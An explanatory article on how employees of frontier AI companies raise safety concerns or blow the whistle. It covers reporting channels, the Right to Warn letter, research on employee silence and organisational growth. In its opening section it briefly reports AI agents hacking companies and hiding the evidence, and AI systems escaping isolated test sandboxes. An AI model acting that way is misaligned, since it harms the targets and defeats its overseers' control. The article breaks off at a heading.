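# Internal Safety-Concern Reporting and Whistleblowing at AI Companies

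## Safety warnings inside AI companies and where they can go

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Their employees are often the first people able to notice that a model or a decision could cause serious harm. Internal safety-concern reporting means raising such a concern with someone in the company who can act on it. Whistleblowing overlaps with this but is broader, covering disclosures of wrongdoing or danger by current or former insiders to people inside or outside the organisation who can act on them.

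In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI company is preparing to test an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks by itself for an extended period. The test will run in a sandbox, a computing environment that should be sealed off from the internet and the company's other machines. Two colleagues have already approved the setup. The evening before the test, the engineer notices that one software-update service can still connect outside the sandbox, and thinks a capable agent would find it.

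Events in 2026 make the example realistic. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies and tried to hide the evidence, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic also reported that AI systems had escaped supposedly isolated test environments, as the progressive news site Common Dreams noted in *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

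The engineer has a safety concern, which is a good-faith belief that a model, product or decision could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The belief must be honest, but it may turn out to be wrong. An internal channel is any route inside the company for raising such a concern, from a conversation with a manager to an anonymous hotline. Retaliation is adverse treatment of someone for raising a concern, from exclusion from meetings to dismissal.

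The same worry can lead to quite different complaints. If the company's safety framework (its published rules for testing and restricting dangerous models) requires a containment check and somebody skipped it, the engineer is reporting misconduct. An investigator with the logs can establish the facts without knowing much about AI. If the team ran the check and everyone accepts the result, but the engineer thinks the check was too weak for this particular agent, the complaint is a disagreement about risk. The logs can't settle it, and whoever receives it needs both technical judgement and the authority to delay the test. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for reporting dangerous AI capabilities to government, identified a similar problem: AI companies and the evaluators they hire had no clear way to resolve disagreements about the severity of a finding.

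### The routes open to the engineer

The quickest step is to tell a colleague or the manager who is running the test. If the engineer has misread the configuration, a colleague can point that out in minutes. If the engineer is right, the manager can close the connection before morning without a formal procedure. But the manager may also be responsible for meeting the deadline. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw, while the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up.

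By posting a concern in a company-wide chat, an engineer can bypass a reluctant manager, reach people who may know the sandbox better, and leave a dated record. But an engineer who is mistaken will look foolish in front of everyone, and the post spreads the details of a security hole to staff who don't need them.

A formal report goes to a hotline, a compliance office or the legal department, whose staff must act on it. Microsoft employees, for instance, can report concerns about the company's safety framework through its existing channels, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation, according to company text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But staff who run a general-purpose channel may know more about employment law than about sandboxes, and a three-week inquiry would end too late to stop a test that starts the next day. A safety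 officer or an internal committee that reviews models is better placed to understand the concern and respond in time, provided that the officer can stop a test.

The board of directors can overrule the chief executive but depends on management for much of its information. *How to design an AI ethics board* proposes a separate ethics board as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, which could take a case to the directors and advise the whistleblower on self-protection. This would only work if employees knew about the ethics board and trusted it.

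Outside the company, a government agency may have legal powers to demand answers if the concern falls within its remit. The EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025, as Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Outside evaluators may have technical knowledge that an agency lacks, but they see only what the company shows them. OpenAI let two such organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about its agents' hack of the software company Hugging Face. A dispute arose there in October 2026 over how freely employees may talk to evaluators, KJZZ reported.

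The remaining option is the press. A news story can force a company to answer in public, but the engineer cannot take it back, and a published description of a hole in a sandbox is useful to attackers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warned that people without a trusted route may go public too early and draw malicious actors' attention to a dangerous capability. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article has worked extensively with whistleblowers and found that they usually go to the media as a last resort, after raising the matter informally more than once and then trying an official channel without success.

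Research on other industries supports part of that account. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half first reported inside the organisation and half went straight outside, so the routes are less of a fixed sequence than they look on paper. By the final report, at least 83% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust termination, with the range reflecting unclear records. The sample came from lists of well-known whistleblowers and includes only people who succeeded in getting a warning out, so it misses concerns that a manager quickly resolved. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often internal channels work, and is more useful for understanding what happens when a dispute becomes famous.

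### What only insiders can see

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were employees of the organisation they reported. Whistleblowing in frontier AI probably depends even more on insiders, because so much happens before the public sees anything. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide to writing risk reports about that use, and outsiders can see little of it. A university researcher can probe a released chatbot but not a model that has no public version, and has no way to notice that a scheduled test never took place.

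Companies' own disclosures fill only some of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites an index of major developers' transparency in 2024, on which they scored an average of 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Regulators have since begun to require reports on internal use, but companies write these reports themselves, and an employee may be the only person able to tell that one is wrong.

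Some of this knowledge concerns decisions by top executives. In May 2026 Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in a lawsuit over the company's shift to a for-profit structure. She said the chief executive, Sam Altman, had once told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Harrison Dupré (2026) described the deposition in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. If Murati's account is right, nobody could have detected the episode by studying the model. The public learned of it through a lawsuit about something else.

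Insiders can also be wrong, since each sees only part of the company. The engineer may not know that a network team blocked the update service last week. Such gaps are a good reason to raise a concern with a colleague first.

### Differences from a bank or a hospital

Banks and hospitals also rely on their staff to report problems, and public systems exist to receive those reports. Someone who sees fraud at a bank can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Beri and Baker cite more than $4 billion in penalties from that programme between 2010 and 2023. In medicine, government systems gather reports of complications and equipment failures, as Bommasani and colleagues describe. Such systems work best where people broadly agree on what counts as a reportable event, and no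 such agreement covers the engineer's leaky sandbox.

Many existing whistleblower protections focus on violations of the law, but many of the harms that AI workers fear would not involve breaking any law at the time of the warning. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be plainly risky without violating any statute.

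Experts also disagree about how likely the harms are. One US statute protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that such a danger may be difficult to prove when experts' assessments differ so widely. The engineer might put the chance of an escape at one in fifty and a colleague at one in ten thousand, and neither has a long enough record of past accidents to settle the disagreement.

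Money can also be at stake. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that bars current or former workers from criticising the company. He was prepared to forfeit vested equity (shares he had already earned) worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024). OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised to drop the clause from its standard paperwork.

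Speed may matter as much as any of these. In Beri and Baker's cases, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. A report made after a year can still stop a three-year fraud, but it comes too late to stop the release of a model that leaves internal testing within weeks. The companies also change quickly. OpenAI went from a relatively obscure nonprofit to a $90 billion valuation within a year of releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, as the technology newsletter Platformer recounted in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* A firm growing that fast can easily outgrow whatever habits it had for hearing objections.

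### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about this predicament, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

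The signers wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk. The companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and at the time they had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until effective government oversight existed, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes Jacob Hilton, a signer who had left OpenAI, as writing that employees who find that the company has broken a commitment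 "have no one to turn to but the company itself".

The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with equity or other vested benefits.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
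3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the public as well as to those recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the promise about public disclosure, employees should remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process exists. The signers accepted that employees should use that process first once it exists. With such a process in place, the engineer could send the sandbox configuration anonymously to the board, a regulator and an evaluator, and could go to a newspaper without fear of punishment only if that failed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity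 hotline. A hotline into the company would meet only part of the request, since the signers wanted the anonymous process to reach regulators and independent experts too.

Critics found the letter short on specifics. Platformer complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their alarm to their employers' products and decisions, and it found only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times story, from Kokotajlo. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased model GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did so without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the reporter Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, later supported Kokotajlo's allegation.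 Based on insiders' recollections, it reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval.

Platformer also suggested that the letter may lack detail because the signers' agreements with their employers forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but the letter is hard to judge because it would also lack detail if the signers had little to report. Much of what Kokotajlo objected to, however, was not a secret incident. In 2023 he had told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks; by his account, Altman agreed but little changed. The Bing allegation concerns a missed approval, which could be checked against records, while the advice to Altman was a disagreement about risk that Kokotajlo had already raised with the head of the company. None of the four principles would have obliged Altman to act on the advice,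 or even to give reasons for not doing so.

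## Why employees speak up or stay silent

By the time Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should spend more on safety, he had passed several points at which many employees give up. The engineer with the leaky sandbox faces the same ones.

The engineer first has to notice the open connection, which takes access to the configuration and a reason to look at it. The engineer then has to judge how serious it is. Two colleagues have approved the setup, and an engineer who respects them will treat their approval as evidence that the connection is harmless. Even a worried engineer may not feel responsible, since another team maintains the sandbox and has presumably checked it. The engineer also has to guess whether the manager would act on a warning the evening before a test. Speaking up could lead to an awkward conversation, a reputation for fussing or, at worst, the loss of a job.

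A company that wants to hear more warnings needs to know what keeps its employees from speaking up. Training may help people notice problems, and naming an owner for each safety check may settle who is responsible, but neither does much to encourage someone who expects their manager to ignore a warning. An employee who has learned that nobody listens also has little reason to look for problems.

### Exit, voice and silence

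The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses open to people who are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can use voice, which in a company means raising the problem with someone who might act on it. In his theory, loyal people put off leaving and try to change the organisation for as long as they have some hope of influence. The possibility of exit can make voice more effective, since managers may listen to people they are afraid of losing. But if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, so a company can lose its internal critics without silencing anyone.

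Hirschman's theory explains less about the engineer who stays and says nothing. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) notes that later research in his tradition found that people often do not speak up even when they could.

Two of those researchers, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, proposed a theory of organisational silence in 2000. They traced silence partly to managers who dislike negative feedback, assume that employees are self-interested and see dissent as unhealthy. Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and create few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees talk to each other, watch what happens to colleagues who object, and come to share a belief that speaking up is both dangerous and useless. This belief can spread from one topic to many. The theory explains why a whole department may keep quiet about a problem that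 everyone in it can see, which a theory of individual choice doesn't. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Janet Near and Marcia Miceli's model of whistleblowing, first published in 1985, starts with a particular wrong that somebody has seen and follows the decisions of two sides. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and whether to report it. The organisation then decides whether to stop the activity and how to treat the person who reported it. Unlike theories of silence, the model covers what happens after a report, and it includes disclosure to outsiders as well as to the boss. It fits the engineer well if somebody skipped a required check, but less well if the engineer merely thinks the check was too weak, because then there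 may be no wrongdoer to report.

In 2011 James Detert and Amy Edmondson described unspoken rules about speaking to superiors. Employees assume that a suggestion will sound like criticism of whoever set up the current arrangement, and that they need solid data or a ready solution before they say anything. They also believe they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up damages careers. People bring these rules from earlier jobs and life outside work, so a new manager who sincerely wants bad news may still not hear any. The other theories have trouble explaining silence under a good boss. The rule about solid data seems especially harmful for AI safety, since the engineer has only a suspicion about what an agent might do, and the obvious way to get data is to run the test.

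### Why better hospital teams reported more errors

Edmondson had come to the subject through a result that looked wrong in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She had expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Trained investigators tracked errors in eight units at two urban teaching hospitals for six months, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential reports from staff. Of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists sent a separate survey about their unit and its nurse manager, 159 replied.

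The units with better ratings had more detected errors. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson's explanation was that errors enter the statistics only if someone reveals them, and that staff were more willing to reveal their mistakes in units with approachable managers. The correlation between error rates and coaching supports this explanation. It was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart reviews also found. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place.

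Still, the study covered only eight units. A direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rates, which was not significant. Edmondson also could not count undetected errors, so the study cannot show that the open units were safer. Its results still explain why the number of reports is a poor guide to danger. If a frontier AI company received twenty safety concerns from one team and none from another, it would be unwise to assume that the second team had fewer problems.

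The differences appeared between wards of the same hospital. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson described openness as a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, rather than of the whole organisation's culture. Nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there recalled being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

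In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) studied psychological safety, a shared belief among team members that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. She surveyed 427 people in 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Two or three managers who received each team's work also rated the team. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors. Differences in psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour between teams when members rated their own behaviour, and 35% when the outside managers rated it. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because members answered both sets of questions on one form, and a good or bad mood about their team may have affected both sets of answers.

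The survey could not establish whether teams discuss errors because they feel safe, or feel safe because they have discussed errors and nothing bad happened. A 2017 meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues supported most of the associations researchers had predicted for psychological safety, but many were only moderate in strength, according to the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered*.

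Edmondson also proposed that to admit an error, people need both psychological safety and a belief that their team can do something useful with the information. Confidence in the team's abilities predicted learning behaviour. Once the analysis accounted for psychological safety, that confidence added nothing significant in the members' own ratings, but it still added something in the outside managers' ratings. These results are only weak evidence that futility matters less than fear, because the study measured confidence in the team itself. A team can be sure of its own competence and still expect the executives above it to ignore a warning.

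### What silent employees feared

Futility was a more prominent reason when researchers asked people directly why they had kept quiet. Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, all of them part-time MBA students who had volunteered in class. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up in their current job.

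Twelve of the 40 feared that people would see them as a troublemaker, a complainer or something similar, and eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming somebody else. Many gave more than one reason. The sample is too small and unusual for the exact order to mean much, but outright punishment was not the dominant fear.

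Milliken and colleagues argue that the interviewees had good reason to worry about labels. Once coworkers think of someone as a troublemaker, they may hear an ordinary question in a meeting as an attempt to cause trouble. They stop passing on information and become slower to help. The person's work suffers, which seems to confirm the label. A rule against retaliation does little to prevent this, since it can happen without anyone deciding to punish the person.

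Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that co-workers knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had become cautious after a bad experience of their own, and others after seeing what happened to a colleague.

### What people say they would do

Much whistleblowing research relies on what people say they would do in a hypothetical case, because real whistleblowers are hard to find. One pair of researchers needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

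*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intending to blow the whistle than to actually doing it. A survey that finds a strong link between, for example, having a supportive manager and being willing to report may therefore overstate how much such a manager would affect actual reporting. However, the studies differed in design, and some factors had data only for intentions or only for actions.

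In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) surveyed 1,416 employees in Germany, Russia and China. Those who had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report an imagined one. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.35 for imagined crimes and 2.70 for suspected ones. The 2.70 average implies that a little over 40% of the employees who had suspected a crime reported it.

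Fear of retaliation mattered in both groups, but each step up the fear scale went with a drop of 0.32 points in the real cases and only 0.08 in the imagined ones. People seem to underestimate how much fear will affect them in a real case. The gap could also exist because the two groups were different people, or because those who had stayed silent may have remembered more fear than they felt. One of the fear scale's three questions also asked whether people feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, which is closer to futility than to retaliation.

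Measures such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training were associated with more reporting but had no significant effect on fear. Oelrich concluded that companies and lawmakers may reduce actual retaliation without reducing employees' expectation of it.

The evidence on whether rank affects speaking up is mixed. Rank made no significant difference in Oelrich's survey. But Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found in a laboratory experiment and two employee surveys that feeling powerless contributes to silence, according to a research summary from NYU Stern. Both findings may be right, because senior people can feel powerless too, and evidence of a bribe may carry weight whoever presents it. The weight of an opinion about whether a safety test is adequate probably depends more on the standing of the person who gives it.

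### A worked decision

Milliken and colleagues compared the choice to keep quiet to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs each outcome by how likely it is. In a simple version, the engineer speaks up if

h × V > r × C

where h is the chance that speaking leads to a correction, V is the value the engineer places on the correction, r is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost. All four are the engineer's own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

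Suppose that the engineer holds $2 million of equity, believes that retaliation would mean losing all of it, and puts the risk at 5%. The expected cost of speaking is then 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000. How much the engineer must value the correction depends on the chance of being heard:

| Chance of being heard | Value needed at 5% risk of retaliation | Value needed at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200,000 | $40,000 |
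| 10% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| 1% | $10 million | $2 million |

If the engineer thinks an escape has a one-in-fifty chance of happening and would do $50 million of damage, closing the connection is worth $1 million on average. At a 5% risk of retaliation, speaking up makes sense if the chance of being heard is above 10%. A colleague with the same equity who puts the chance of an escape at one in ten thousand would value closing the connection at only $5,000, and would keep quiet even if the manager were certain to listen. Both calculations assume that people count harm to strangers as fully as harm to themselves. If the engineer gave harm to strangers a tenth of that weight, closing the connection would be worth $100,000 to them, and speaking up would only break even if they were certain of being heard.

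The inequality also shows that people who are not afraid may still stay silent if they expect to be ignored. A promise of no retaliation reduces the right-hand side, but if h is zero, the left-hand side is zero however dangerous the test is. Even a low h can be enough to silence someone, because a welcome warning still takes time and uses up some goodwill. If the engineer puts that cost at $5,000 and has no fear of retaliation, a problem worth $1 million to correct is not worth raising when the chance of being heard is below one in 200. For a problem worth $10,000 to correct, the engineer would need at least an even chance.

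Other people's knowledge also lowers h, because h depends on how much difference one more warning would make. An engineer who assumes that one of the two approving colleagues has already mentioned the connection will see little point in repeating it. If everyone on the team assumes the same, no one tells the manager.

These calculations probably understate the risk of speaking up. They treat a 5% chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000, but most people would consider it worse if the equity were most of their savings. Fear can also raise an employee's estimate of r. Milliken and colleagues cite research suggesting that frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear and so overestimate the danger. If the engineer's estimate rises from 5% to 20%, the expected cost becomes $400,000, though nothing about the company has changed. The harm is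 also not only financial. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of research, found that the period after whistleblowing often brings significant harm to the people who reported.

Yet some people speak up even when the risks clearly outweigh the likely benefits. Kokotajlo, for example, risked his equity with no assurance that his criticism would change anything. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, while money played a part in 27%. Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe their motives as noble, and the researchers tried to correct for this by comparing accounts from several people. But colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong principles, so the 87% figure does not show that principles explain why some people speak up and others don't.

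A sense of duty, which the inequality leaves out, makes it harder to stay silent. So does identity, for an engineer who took the job to make AI safe and would struggle to keep that self-image after saying nothing. Loyalty to colleagues may lead the engineer to speak up to spare the team a disaster, or to keep quiet to spare the two colleagues who approved the setup. One could add a term to the inequality for each of these motives, but with enough extra terms it would fit any decision after the fact and be useless for predicting what an employee will do.

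### What AI employees have reported

Almost none of this research involved AI companies, and there is little direct evidence from their staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and run an anonymous survey of insiders. A large share did not know of or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page campaigning for the companies to publish their policies. Employees also suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that could make their working lives harder. One former insider said that managers were automatically told who had attended training on how to report.

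One survey respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt poorly informed about the procedures and was uncomfortable asking. These answers resemble what the MBA students had described two decades earlier. However, AIWI gives no sample size, percentages or recruitment method for this research, so readers can't tell what proportion it means by "a large share". People who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The findings are good evidence that the distrust exists at some companies, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

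AIWI was running a more careful survey in June 2026. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know of. AIWI planned to publish a report on the results.

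The survey's design shows how hard this group is to study. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, so AIWI tries to exclude impostors through targeted recruitment, questions about trivia that only insiders would know, and checks for contradictory answers. It promises respondents that it collects no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might well put off a cautious employee. Some may also have been wary because an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign for published policies, as The Information reported.

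Employees' ignorance of the reporting channels should be easier to fix than their belief that reporting is pointless. Of the six companies AIWI originally rated, only OpenAI had made its policy public, and Anthropic has since published its own, as Transformer reported. Reading a policy will not persuade employees who think reporting is pointless, because they need examples of reports that changed something.

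The older findings apply only partly to AI companies. The differences between teams probably carry over, since they don't seem specific to nursing or furniture. If so, a company-wide average could hide a team in which nobody dares to speak. The fear of becoming known as difficult should also carry over, at least where people depend on colleagues for information and computing time. The percentages should not carry over, because the concerns are different. Oelrich's respondents had suspected fraud or corruption, and a nurse who finds the wrong drug in a drip knows that it is an error. An engineer who has doubts about a sandbox can't be as sure that something is wrong, and secrecy may rule out asking a friend at another company.

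The stakes for the individual also differ. Unlike most nurses, an AI employee may have $2 million of equity to lose. But a sought-after AI researcher may be able to find another good job within weeks, which makes dismissal less frightening than it would be for most people. By Hirschman's reasoning, having other job options also makes it easier to leave than to stay and argue.

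## How growth, secrecy and competition change open discussion

At a company of sixty people, the engineer with the leaky sandbox might need only five minutes to raise the concern. The engineer would know who maintains the sandbox, would probably know both colleagues who approved the setup, and could go to a founder if none of them took the problem seriously. At a company of five thousand, the engineer may never have met any of these people.

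### Dissent without a procedure

The management scholar William Ouchi argued in 1980 that an organisation can coordinate its members through prices, rules or shared beliefs, and he called an organisation that relies on shared beliefs a clan. Members of a clan can leave much unwritten because they expect each other to want the same result, so they take an objection as an attempt to help. But newcomers need time and a lot of contact with people who already hold the shared beliefs to absorb them.

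*Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025) describes a company with some of these traits. Almost everything ran on Slack, a workplace chat program, and top executives regularly joined in. Staff started projects without asking permission, and people advanced mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year, left on good terms and wrote mostly about building products. His account is good evidence that an ordinary employee could get an executive's attention, but weaker evidence of how the executive would respond to a request to delay a launch.

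An Anthropic employee described a similar situation in an online discussion in 2024. When someone asked how the company's anonymous line for reporting breaches of its safety framework worked, he explained the procedure but said that in reality he would just post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate. That would usually be a public channel, but for restricted work it might be a private one, and he would message the team lead if he had no access. He said colleagues already posted small "just wanted to check" questions this way, and he was very confident that the company would welcome more serious reports too. He had to search a list of links to find the formal line.

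The engineer is probably right to prefer Slack for a problem this urgent, since many people could check the configuration within minutes. He was confident because he had seen small concerns handled well, which someone in their second week has not had time to see.

### Headcount

During French-Owen's year at OpenAI, the company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to company stock market filing figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Its headcount had risen by about 170% in the preceding year, so more than six in ten employees had been there for less than a year.

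In a firm of 5,300, most people don't know what happened to the last person who objected, as everyone would in a firm of sixty, so they rely on the unspoken rules they learned in earlier jobs. French-Owen noted that many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and that teams differed so much that there was "no single OpenAI experience".

Founders also run out of time. If each employee raises one serious concern a year, the founder of a sixty-person company hears about one a week. The founder of a 5,300-person company would hear more than twenty every working day. Someone has to filter them, and that person decides which ones the founder hears.

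A larger audience can also make each person feel less responsible for acting. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what they believed was another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of each other, at least one would act 84% of the time, about as often as the lone listeners did.

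Another of their experiments from that year suggests that this independence matters. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it. When three students sat together, anyone reported it in only three of eight groups. If the students in groups had acted independently and been as likely to report it as those alone, someone would have done so about 98% of the time. But they could see each other staying calm. A large Slack channel may be more like the smoky room than the intercom, because everyone can see that nobody else has objected to the sandbox. However, the students were strangers with no assigned duties, unlike an engineer whose job includes checking the sandbox.

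### Who can judge a warning

Most members of a small research group can follow each other's work. In a large company, perhaps a dozen people can judge whether a particular agent would find and exploit an open update service, and some of them may have built the agent's sandbox. A concern about a model's knowledge of viruses would need a different dozen people to judge it. Everyone else has to rely on the reputation of the person giving the warning.

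Knowledge of how other industries handle danger may be even scarcer. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major model launches, resigned around the start of October 2026. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. He may have had such colleagues without meeting them, since the company employs thousands of people, but his work on the safety reports made him more likely than most to meet them.

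Few people at an AI company are qualified to judge a safety warning, so where they work affects who hears it. OpenAI has moved these people repeatedly. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). The AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for human-level AI, ended that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that by August 2024, by his count, OpenAI had lost nearly half of its roughly 30 staff working on the long-term safety of human-level AI. He said some of those who remained had moved to teams where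 they could do similar work.

Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded another team, Mission Alignment, and transferred its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission, so it is debatable whether it counts as a safety team. In July the company put safety and research under a single leader, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that safety staff who report to a research leader have less independence and less power to delay a product.

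In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its story, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and noted that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for the separate risks. The disagreement seems to be partly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

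The new arrangement might help the engineer, because a cybersecurity specialist who sits with the people running the test can look at the sandbox that afternoon. TNW acknowledged that a central safety team, by contrast, can file warnings and forget them. But the specialist now works alongside the people who want the test to go ahead, and it may be unclear who should handle a concern that falls between cybersecurity and self-improvement. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

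Through its reorganisations, OpenAI often changed who was responsible for hearing warnings about danger. The changes suggest that warnings lost influence, but the evidence for that comes mostly from people who left. Early in August, shortly after the reported break-up, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Somebody there could evidently still delay a model, although OpenAI did not say who made the decision.

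### What employees may know

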